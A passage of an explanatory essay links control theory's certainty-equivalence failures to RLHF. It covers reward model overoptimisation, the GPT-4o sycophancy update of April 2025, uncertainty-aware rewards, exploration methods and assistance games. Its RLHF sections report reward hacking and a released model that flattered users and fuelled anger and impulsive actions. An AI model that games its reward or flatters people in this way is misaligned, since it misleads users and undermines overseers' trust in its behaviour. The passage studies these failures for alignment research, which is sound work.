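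The simplest remedy for turn-off is to set a minimum size for the action. Ritschel notes that this doesn't prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance whenever it occurs. Another remedy is to cap the uncertainty and act as strongly as necessary to stay below the cap. If a person is in the room, both remedies guarantee that they will be disturbed, and the cap is less predictable because it doesn't limit the size of the disturbance in advance.

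### Settling on a false estimate

A certainty-equivalent controller can also fail without swings or warnings. In the two-day thermostat problem, a certainty-equivalent assistant changes the temperature by its estimate of $\theta$, the change the person would like best. If a few misleading reports bring the estimate close to zero, the assistant hardly changes the temperature. The next reports are then almost pure noise and get almost no weight, so the estimate stays close to zero.

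Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, prove that this can happen for any $\theta$ other than zero. Their theorem covers controllers that estimate $\theta$ by least squares (the value that best fits all past observations) and choose an action that rises or falls steadily with the estimate. If the noise follows a bell curve and some estimate leads to an action of zero, the controller has a positive probability of converging to that estimate, which they call incomplete learning. The estimate converges to the truth if the sum of the squared actions grows without limit, but the controller gets stuck if the sum levels off.

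The probability that the estimate settles on a wrong value need not be small. In one simulation, the true value of $\theta$ was 2.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 3, and the controller chose an action equal to its estimate minus one, so it took no action when its estimate was 1. In 20 per cent of 2,000 runs, the estimate converged to 1 within 10,000 periods and was still there after 30,000.

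A controller can stay stuck on a false estimate even when the true parameter changes. Keskin and Zeevi let $\theta$ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, and again a fifth of the runs settled at 1. A controller that takes no action can't detect that the effect of acting has changed. The estimates did escape when $\theta$ moved away from the false value fast enough, and also when the controller discarded old observations according to a rule given in the paper. Discarding observations requires no planned experiments, but it works by keeping the estimate responsive to recent noise, so a person living with such a controller would still experience the variation, even though nobody planned it.

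The problem can also arise when the action is not zero. As Keskin and Zeevi recount, Borkar and Varaiya studied systems in 1979 that jump between states with probabilities that depend on the action and on an unknown parameter. They showed that a controller that estimates the parameter and acts on its estimate may never identify it. The estimate can settle on any value that correctly predicts what happens under the actions the controller chooses based on it, even if it is wrong about every other action. Suppose that people who like 21 °C and people who like 23 °C both say "fine" at 21 °C. An assistant that wrongly concludes that someone likes 21 °C will hear "fine" every day and never find out that the person would prefer 23 °C. The same can happen to AI systems that optimise an estimate of human preferences as if it were true.

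Researchers at first underestimated the risk of acting as if an estimate were correct. *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates* (Taylor and Anderson, 1976) simulated a certainty-equivalent controller for a linear system with two unknown parameters, and concluded that it converges to the right action with probability one. The problem was motivated by choosing drug doses that bring a patient's response to a set level. *Certainty Equivalence and an Identification Problem from Econometry* (Sternby, 1978) showed that identification fails in a simplified version of the model. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) then disproved the convergence claim for the model itself. For some parameter values, the action has a positive probability of converging to the highest or lowest one allowed when the right action lies in between.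 Simulations can easily miss such a failure if it is rare, and they can't show that it is impossible.

den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, mention a later result by Chen and Hu that certainty equivalence does find the right action in this problem if the controller starts with a prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. The result doesn't hold for every problem, and the online florist example below is one where it fails.

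### Learning what buyers will pay

The clearest results on incomplete learning involving people come from pricing. A seller can learn what a product is worth to buyers only by setting a price and seeing how many accept. Suppose expected demand at price $p$ is $\alpha + \beta p$, with $\beta$ negative. Revenue is price times demand, so the best price is $-\alpha/(2\beta)$. In each period, a certainty-equivalent seller re-estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from past sales and sets the price that would be best if those estimates were correct.

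If the true demand at price $p$ is $10 - p$, the best price is 5, which brings in revenue of 25. A seller who estimates demand as $15 - 3p$ thinks buyers are three times as sensitive to price as they really are. This seller charges 2.50 and expects to sell 7.5 units. The true demand at 2.50 is also 7.5, so sales match the forecast every period and the seller has no reason to doubt the estimate, but a quarter of the possible revenue is lost each time. A seller can get stuck at a price of 4 in the same way, with the estimate $12 - 1.5p$, and at infinitely many other prices.

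Den Boer and Zwart prove that a certainty-equivalent seller who faces linear demand with normally distributed noise has a positive probability of never converging to the best price. In their proof, the price can jump in the third period to the highest one allowed and stay there. They concede that this may be very unlikely and that a manager who saw it would raise the maximum price. But their simulations suggest that prices also settle inside the allowed range, and that the final price differs from the best one with probability one.

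They also explain why this problem is harder than the dosing one. In both, the estimates can stop changing once the forecast matches the observed average. When the controller aims for a known target, as in dosing, a match means the response is on target, so the action is right even if the estimates are wrong. A seller has no such target, because the demand at the best price is unknown, and can forecast demand correctly while charging a bad price. Similarly, an assistant learning what a person wants may predict the person's reactions perfectly at the settings it uses and still be using the wrong settings.

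Requiring a minimum amount of price variation fixes this. Den Boer and Zwart have the seller charge the certainty-equivalent price unless it falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of all earlier prices, in which case the seller charges the best price outside the interval. The interval shrinks over time, so the price can still converge.

The cost of learning determines how fast it should shrink. In the example, a price that is off by $\delta$ loses $\delta^2$ of revenue. The information that prices give about the slope of demand is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the average price, which is close to the best price once the seller has learned something. Each unit of information therefore costs the seller about the same amount of revenue. If the total loss so far is $S$, the remaining squared error in the price is at least of the order of $1/S$, and so is the loss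 in the next period. The total loss over $T$ periods therefore grows at least like $\sqrt{T}$.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, prove that no pricing policy can keep its worst-case loss over $T$ periods, relative to a seller who knows the demand, below a constant times $\sqrt{T}$. A stuck seller and a seller who spends a fixed share of all periods on experiments both do far worse, with losses proportional to $T$. They also prove that a policy comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound if the sum of squared price deviations grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{t}$ and the sum of squared departures from the certainty-equivalent price stays below a constant multiple of $\sqrt{t}$.

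One policy that qualifies keeps every price at least $\kappa t^{-1/4}$ away from the average of earlier prices, where the seller chooses $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the minimum distance is 0.50 in period 16 and 0.10 in period 10,000. Another charges two fixed test prices, each in about $\sqrt{t}$ of the first $t$ periods. Neither requires the seller to calculate the value of information or plan over beliefs, so both are much easier to use than exact dual control. However, a dual controller leaves the heating alone once further learning isn't worth the discomfort, while these policies keep varying the price forever, though less and less. The theorems also count only the seller's loss, which leaves out the extra amount paid by a buyer who is charged 6 instead of 5 because of an experiment.

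Other sellers already know how buyers respond to one price. Keskin and Zeevi have in mind banks that keep the same interest rate on consumer loans for long periods, and so know the demand at that rate very well but not at any other. Only one number is left to learn, and every price except the current one provides information about it, so a well-designed policy can keep the loss down to the order of $\log T$. A certainty-equivalent seller can still get stuck, this time at the old price. An assistant that takes over a home where the thermostat has been set to 20 °C for years could make the same mistake, since it would have excellent evidence about 20 °C and almost none about other temperatures.

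Sometimes an action provides no information. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist that bids for paid search clicks. If the florist bids nothing, visitors still arrive, but the florist gets no evidence on whether bidding would be profitable. When the initial belief gave only a 2 per cent probability that clicks respond well to bids, the certainty-equivalent planner never bid, even though it updated its belief by Bayes' rule, and it gave up more than half of the achievable revenue every season.

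Mohammadi's remedy is posterior sampling. The agent draws one possible market at random from its belief and acts as if that market were the true one. With one draw per season, it took about fifty seasons on average to place its first bid, as one would expect from a 2 per cent chance. With a new draw in every period, it took about three seasons. But in a strong market, without the pessimistic starting belief, certainty equivalence lost 11 dollars over 500 seasons while posterior sampling lost 25, because the certainty-equivalent agent's ordinary plans already produced informative data.

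### Where trusting the estimate is close to optimal

In some problems, ordinary variation makes deliberate probing nearly unnecessary. The most important are linear-quadratic problems, in which the system responds linearly to the controller and costs are quadratic. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), by Mania, Tu and Recht, shows that the extra cost of acting on an estimated model is proportional to the square of the error in the model's parameters, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to a quarter. For an earlier method that allowed for the uncertainty, the guaranteed limit on extra cost fell only in proportion to the error.

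*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), by Simchowitz and Foster, shows that an equally simple method is enough for a controller that learns as it goes. LQR stands for the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller for these problems. The controller estimates the system, acts on the estimate and adds a little random noise to its actions, reducing the noise over time. Its loss over $T$ steps then grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and no method can improve on that rate.

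The added noise is essential when the whole system is unknown. Suppose neither $a$ nor $b$ is known in $x' = ax + bu + \text{noise}$, and the controller always sets $u = -x$. It can then learn only the difference $a - b$ from the data. A system with $a = b = 1$ looks exactly like one with $a = b = 2$, although the second needs watching far more closely, since its errors double at every step if the controller does nothing. Small random changes in $u$ separate the two cases. This is the same fix as in pricing, and the loss grows at the same rate. The results show that, in these problems, a controller can probe very crudely and lose little compared with the best possible method, not that it can do without probing.

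They hold partly because quadratic costs are flat near the optimum, so small mistakes do little harm. Comfort may be roughly like this within a degree or two of the preferred temperature. For many preferences, though, harm rises more abruptly. If someone has a nut allergy, half a nut does them more than a quarter of the harm of a whole one.

The controller also has a known target, so if its estimate is poor, it can detect the state moving away from that target. Preference learning has no known target to check against, so the pricing results apply to it more closely than the results on regulators do.

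Random disturbances also keep the system moving, so a linear-quadratic controller gets varied data even when its goal is to hold everything still. An assistant that controls room temperature may benefit in the same way, because sunshine, visitors and open windows change the temperature, and it can learn from the person's complaints without experimenting. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows that a seller who already knows how price affects demand needs no experiments, because the chosen prices don't interfere with learning the rest. But an assistant that chooses which news stories someone sees gets no reaction to the stories it never shows, and outside disturbances won't supply those reactions.

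Finally, the theory assumes that the estimate is good enough to begin with. Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, point out that the guarantee of Mania and colleagues applies only if the certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the true system, which it may not do when the uncertainty is large. The controller in the heater example is unlikely to meet this condition, because acting on the estimate $m = 1$ shrinks the distance from the target only if $b$ lies between 0 and 2, and the initial belief gives that a probability of only 26 per cent. Umenberger and Schön therefore optimise for the most likely system but require the controller to stabilise every system that is still plausible. They also direct its exploration to the parameters that matter most for control.

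The early period could matter most to a person. If the total loss grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per day becomes negligible after enough days, even if the first week was bad. But someone whose bedroom was at 12 °C on the second night may unplug the assistant by the third, before the average has improved.

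## AI systems that optimise an estimate of human preferences as if it were true

Developers of language models often estimate what people prefer and then train their models to score as highly as possible on the estimate. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is close to certainty-equivalent control, and some of its failures resemble those of the seller who settles on a bad price.

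### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer usually starts with a language model already trained to imitate good answers. In the first step, this model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a human rater picks the better of each pair.

In the second step, the developer trains another network, the reward model, to give every answer a number $\hat r$. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$.

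In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, also called the policy, and $\pi_0$ is the initial model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, measured in nats, says how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the initial ones, and the developer sets the weight $\tau$. The best policy for this objective multiplies the initial probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r/\tau}$ and rescales. A simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, skips the third step. The initial model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

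### How far this is certainty equivalence

The reward model is a best estimate, but the third step treats it as the truth. A score of 3 counts the same whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. The usual reward model's scores don't show the difference, because training with the Bradley–Terry formula gives a single number and no measure of uncertainty, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out.

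An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can go wrong. Three answers have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives partial credit for an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of, so it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose the initial model gives these answers with probabilities of 50, 49 and 1 per cent. Lowering $\tau$ has the following effect.

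| KL weight $\tau$ | Share of the third answer | Average estimated reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, but strong optimisation finds the rare answer that the model ranks wrongly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that the influence of the reward model's errors grows exponentially as the KL weight falls.

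The KL penalty is a crude form of caution. It keeps the policy near the kind of answer that raters have compared, much as the cautious controller keeps its turns of the dial small. But the cautious controller's restraint depends on how uncertain it is, while the KL penalty is the same for equally large moves towards well-understood and poorly understood answers.

A certainty-equivalent controller re-estimates after each action, but a single round of RLHF has no such correction, because the raters never see the answers that the optimisation produces. Many developers therefore repeat the process, collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers and training a new reward model on them, which restores the feedback loop. The policy also picks its answers at random, which gives the comparisons some variety, but nobody plans that variety, so this is still what Tse called accidental learning.

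### True and estimated reward come apart

To measure the damage, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed to know the true reward, but collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

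The estimated reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(A - Bd), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A' - B'\log d),$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = A/2B$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

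Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty raised the estimated reward for a given KL divergence but not the true reward, so its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Optimising an imperfect reward model doesn't always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which is harmless because the ranking stays correct. If the errors are independent noise that follows a bell curve, the true reward still rises with the estimated one, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, if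 longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping.

Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied training with rewards based on a checklist of criteria. In a medical experiment, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score used in training climbed to 72 per cent.

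Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Their model treats training as a search for the best of many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't lead the policy to anything better than the best of those. The reward of the best answer in a large sample rises very slowly as the sample grows. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, would raise the limit on reward by only about 40 per cent.

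In their main experiment, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward. A plain logarithm of $M$ accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The practical advice is to let the permitted KL divergence grow with $\log M$, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. The developer would then limit the policy according to how much they know, as a cautious controller limits its actions.

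Repeated rounds of training also reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had predicted, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $B'd\log k$ to the true reward. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models and a simulated rater. In the first round, the true reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and none eliminated over-optimisation.

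All these experiments used a model or an automatic grader in place of people. They therefore measure how badly a reward model copies its labels, but not the added error when raters' choices don't reflect what is good for them or for users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That second kind of error reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

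The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, neither account establishes how much of the problem came from the buttons.

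OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

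The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the error because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Anyone who rewarded flattery in training would probably have rewarded it in the test too. Den Boer and Zwart's seller has the same problem when sales match the forecast at a bad price. In both cases, the check relies on evidence that the estimate already explains. The testers' unease was valuable because it came from a different source of evidence.

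By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and removed the whole update, including the parts that may have been harmless. The company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, to add sycophancy tests and to try an opt-in "alpha" phase. By its own count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

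### Caution about uncertain rewards

One group of fixes makes the optimiser account for uncertainty in the reward model. Averaging over the belief, as the cautious controller does, has less effect in RLHF than it had with the heater, where the controller minimised a squared distance. RLHF maximises the reward itself, so the average depends only on the mean reward and not on the variance.

Calculating the expected true reward from each score discounts unreliable scores. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true reward plus independent noise. Gao and colleagues give a formula in which the expected true reward is the score divided by the sum of 1 and the noise variance. An answer that scores 3 with a noise variance of 3 then has an expected reward of 0.75, while an answer that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has one of 1.6. An optimiser that treats the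 scores as true rewards picks the first answer, although the second has the higher expected reward.

Most of the proposed repairs also penalise variance. Developers usually estimate it by training an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points and seeing where they disagree. In 2024 work that Hahami and colleagues build on, Coste and colleagues tried three rules for combining the models' scores: use the average, use the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average.

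Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can shift the belief towards low rewards but pays for each shift in KL divergence. The reward to optimise is then

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

which equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$ if the belief about the reward is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A very large $\tau$ gives the average rule and a very small one the lowest-score rule. They propose using the same $\tau$ as in the KL penalty, so that the developer has one less number to tune.

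Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2, perhaps because only those two detected an invented citation. All ten score a duller answer at 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, 1.2. With $\tau = 1$, the formula lowers its score to −0.46, so the duller answer is chosen. The bell-curve version gives −0.08 and the same choice. But with $\tau = 0.25$, the bell-curve version gives −3.92, which is lower than any of the ten scores, so it can be far too pessimistic when the reward models fall into groups with very different scores.

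A more basic weakness of ensembles is that their members can share a mistake. Ten reward models trained on comparisons by raters who like flattery will all score flattery highly, so a penalty for disagreement won't correct the mistake. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 per cent.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one when each model had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, both averaging the models' scores and taking their lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to the method that pooled all the comparisons.

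Bayesian reward models estimate uncertainty within a single network. One version represents uncertainty about only the last layer's weights, as a bell curve, which takes much less computation than running ten networks. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, break the reward into a few non-negative factors to separate quality from misleading signs of it, such as length. They report substantially less over-optimisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers when the features the reward model uses are unusual compared with those of the initial model's answers. This is closer to real caution than the KL penalty is, because it responds to the kinds of novelty that could mislead the reward model.

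### Could cautious training turn itself off?

Turn-off requires a feedback loop between caution and learning. A single round of training has no such loop, so an answer that the penalty rules out stays ruled out. Repeated rounds can create a loop because the penalty makes answers rare when the reward model is uncertain about them. Raters then hardly ever see those answers, and the next reward model is just as uncertain about them.

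The formula above shows how strong this effect could be. If the initial model gives two answers equally often and they have the same estimated reward, but one estimate is certain and the other has variance $\sigma^2$, then after optimisation the uncertain answer is $e^{-\sigma^2/2\tau^2}$ times as likely as the certain one. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the uncertain answer appears 38 per cent of the time. With $\tau = 0.25$, it appears about once in 3,000 answers, so a round of 1,000 comparisons would include it less than once on average, even if it is much better than the certain one.

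The experiments described here don't measure this directly. Wolf and colleagues come closest, because their lowest-score rule is cautious and they used it over several rounds. Its good results by the fourth round are some evidence against severe turn-off. But four rounds are few, and the true reward can rise even if the policy never tries some better answers. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a related problem in methods meant to explore. Their exploration bonuses are hard to estimate from limited data, so the policy can give up too early on kinds of answer it has barely tested.

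Optimising an estimate of preferences too hard can also stop a system from learning more about them. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy instead of the initial model, long optimisation made the answers less varied. The average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the raters kept supplying new comparisons. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, comparing two of its answers reveals little about what people prefer.

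### Probing with chosen comparisons

The other group of repairs involves choosing comparisons for the information they will provide. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had a small language model write 100 answers to each prompt and compared four ways of picking two to show a simulated rater. The passive method, standard in RLHF, picks two at random. Boltzmann exploration is more likely to pick answers with high estimated rewards. "Infomax" uses an ensemble of ten small networks and picks the pair for which their predictions of the rater's choice differ most. Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then draws others until one gives a different answer the highest score.

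Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the performance that the passive method reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it also collects comparisons of answers already known to be poor. The refinement of dual control that counts only task-relevant uncertainty addresses the same problem.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked the estimates for one prompt, on which the simulated rater preferred one answer to another 57.5 per cent of the time. Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward estimate, came to favour the wrong answer and still did after 40,000 comparisons. Double Thompson sampling was also wrong at times, but its range of uncertainty still included the right ranking, so it continued exploring and corrected the error. One prompt is weak evidence, but the Boltzmann failure looks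 like the incomplete learning of Keskin and Zeevi's controllers.

Many of the same researchers scaled this up in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used a 9-billion-parameter language model, 200,000 training prompts and an ensemble of 100 small networks. From 16 answers to each prompt, they chose the pair that the networks disagreed about most. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

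With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched the performance of ordinary single-round RLHF trained on 200,000. Probing accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also updates both models after every 64 comparisons and uses a small correction that stops performance from collapsing during training. The researchers expect a thousandfold advantage at a million comparisons, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

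Other methods build the incentive to explore into the training objective. Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) adds a bonus that steers the policy towards answers whose value is uncertain. Zhang's method calculates its bonus from the comparisons already collected. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) presents a method that directs comparisons towards the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified model, Li and Yan prove that the total loss over $T$ comparisons grows no faster than a power of $T$. The designer can adjust the exponent, but it always exceeds one half, so the guarantee can approach but not match the $\sqrt{T}$ of the pricing problem.

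An exploration bonus favours answers whose value is uncertain, while a penalty for uncertainty disfavours them. A developer can use both by exploring when collecting comparisons and being cautious in what the public receives. This works as long as the raters have agreed to read odd or bad answers. If the comparisons come from users in the middle of a conversation, as the thumbs data did, then the person who asked for help gets the experimental answer. None of the exploration methods above accounts for the harm this could do. They count only the number of comparisons, so a comparison about drinking water is treated the same as one about whether to stop taking a medicine.

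### A stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to objectives that a designer writes by hand. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself. A designer usually chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. If $w$ is the true reward and $\tilde w$ the written one, the response model is

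$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)},$$

where $V_w(\tilde w)$ is how good the robot's behaviour in those situations would be, judged by $w$, if it optimised $\tilde w$. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written reward to a belief about the true one.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer has only dirt, grass and targets in mind, so the reward contains no useful information about lava. If the robot later meets lava in the real world and takes the written reward literally, it drives straight through. Under inverse reward design, the robot infers that the designer would have written the same reward whatever they thought of lava, since lava made no difference to the behaviour they were considering. It therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at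 the start.

A robot can be very uncertain about the value of lava and still cross it. Suppose the route across the lava saves 2 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to the lava itself being worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava's average value is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses to save the 2 points. As in RLHF, averaging ignores the variance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. In that case crossing would lose a net 8 points, so the robot takes the longer route around the lava.

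The same rule would keep the robot off a newly paved road, because the designer hadn't thought of paving either. The robot can't tell whether something new is harmless or deadly without more evidence, and it will never get that evidence by avoiding both. It could find out by asking the designer one question, but in this model the designer speaks only once, before the robot sets out.

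## Giving the machine the person's own payoff as its goal

In an assistance game, unlike in inverse reward design, the person and the machine interact in the same world over many steps. Both receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to learn what the person wants, since it can't do well otherwise.

### Who knows what

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a person and a machine. At the start, a preference parameter $\theta$ is drawn at random from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At each step, both players see the state of the world, $s$, and the person chooses an action $a_H$ while the machine chooses an action $a_M$. Both receive the same payoff, $R(s, a_H, a_M; \theta)$, and the world moves to a new state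 with probabilities that depend on both actions. Each player sees what the other did. The machine can base its choices only on the states and actions it has seen so far.

The machine's goal is always to serve the person, and only its belief about how to do that changes. If someone makes coffee every morning, the machine should learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself.

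The game also differs from RLHF, where a system gains whenever a rater approves. In the game, the payoff depends on $\theta$, so an answer that wins approval without helping adds nothing to the payoff. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason to prefer assistance games. In practice the machine still has to infer $\theta$ from behaviour, and if its response model treated every thumbs-up as proof that an answer helped, the machine would again have a reason to flatter the person.

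### Asking and waiting as parts of a plan

Games with private information are usually much harder to solve than single-player problems, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. An assistance game is simpler because the only private information is $\theta$, which the person has from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an imaginary coordinator can replace the two players. The coordinator sees only what both players see. Before each step, it gives the machine an action and the person a rule for what to do under each possible $\theta$. The machine can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, just as the thermostat needed only its mean and variance.

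If the designer also fixes a response model, $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$, only the machine's side remains to be solved. With $b$ for the belief, the best expected payoff from here on is

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a_M} \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a_H,a_M;\theta) + \gamma\,V(s',b')\big], \qquad b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later payoffs count. This is the thermostat's Bellman equation with payoffs in place of discomfort. The machine's action changes the situation that the person faces next, and the person's response then changes the belief. A question is simply an action that leads to a situation in which people with different preferences respond differently. The machine asks, waits or probes when doing so raises $V$, so the designer doesn't have to add a reward for learning.

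A 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with learning a reward first and acting afterwards. Shah gave an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust now, ask Alice when she gets home and then add the filling.

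Suppose the right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one 4, a question lowers her payoff by 1, and a late dinner lowers it by 2. Guessing now is worth 6 on average, asking before starting to bake is worth 7, and making the crust before asking is worth 9. A reward learner can't carry out this last plan because it has two separate modules. One forms a belief about what Alice wants, and the other then maximises expected reward under that belief and has no way to ask.

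Combining the modules also leads to better questions. In Shah's caricature, a household robot whose only goal is to learn $\theta$ asks when you like to have dinner, then what colour you would paint your house, then where you would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer reveals something about your preferences, but a robot that also plans its own actions can postpone the question about aliens until their arrival seems likely.

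A machine with the person's payoff as its goal can also learn while it helps. In Shah's example, a robot starts by clearing the dirty dishes, which needs doing whatever the person wants. It then notices that the person is collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward learner would have to watch the person make one whole pie before helping with the next.

Shah and colleagues found that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game restricted to two phases, with all the communication in the first. The best assistant therefore can't do worse than the best reward learner. This result compares ideal agents, as Shah acknowledges, so it doesn't show which of the two is easier to build.

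### The person has a dual control problem too

A person who knows that the machine is watching can choose actions partly to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

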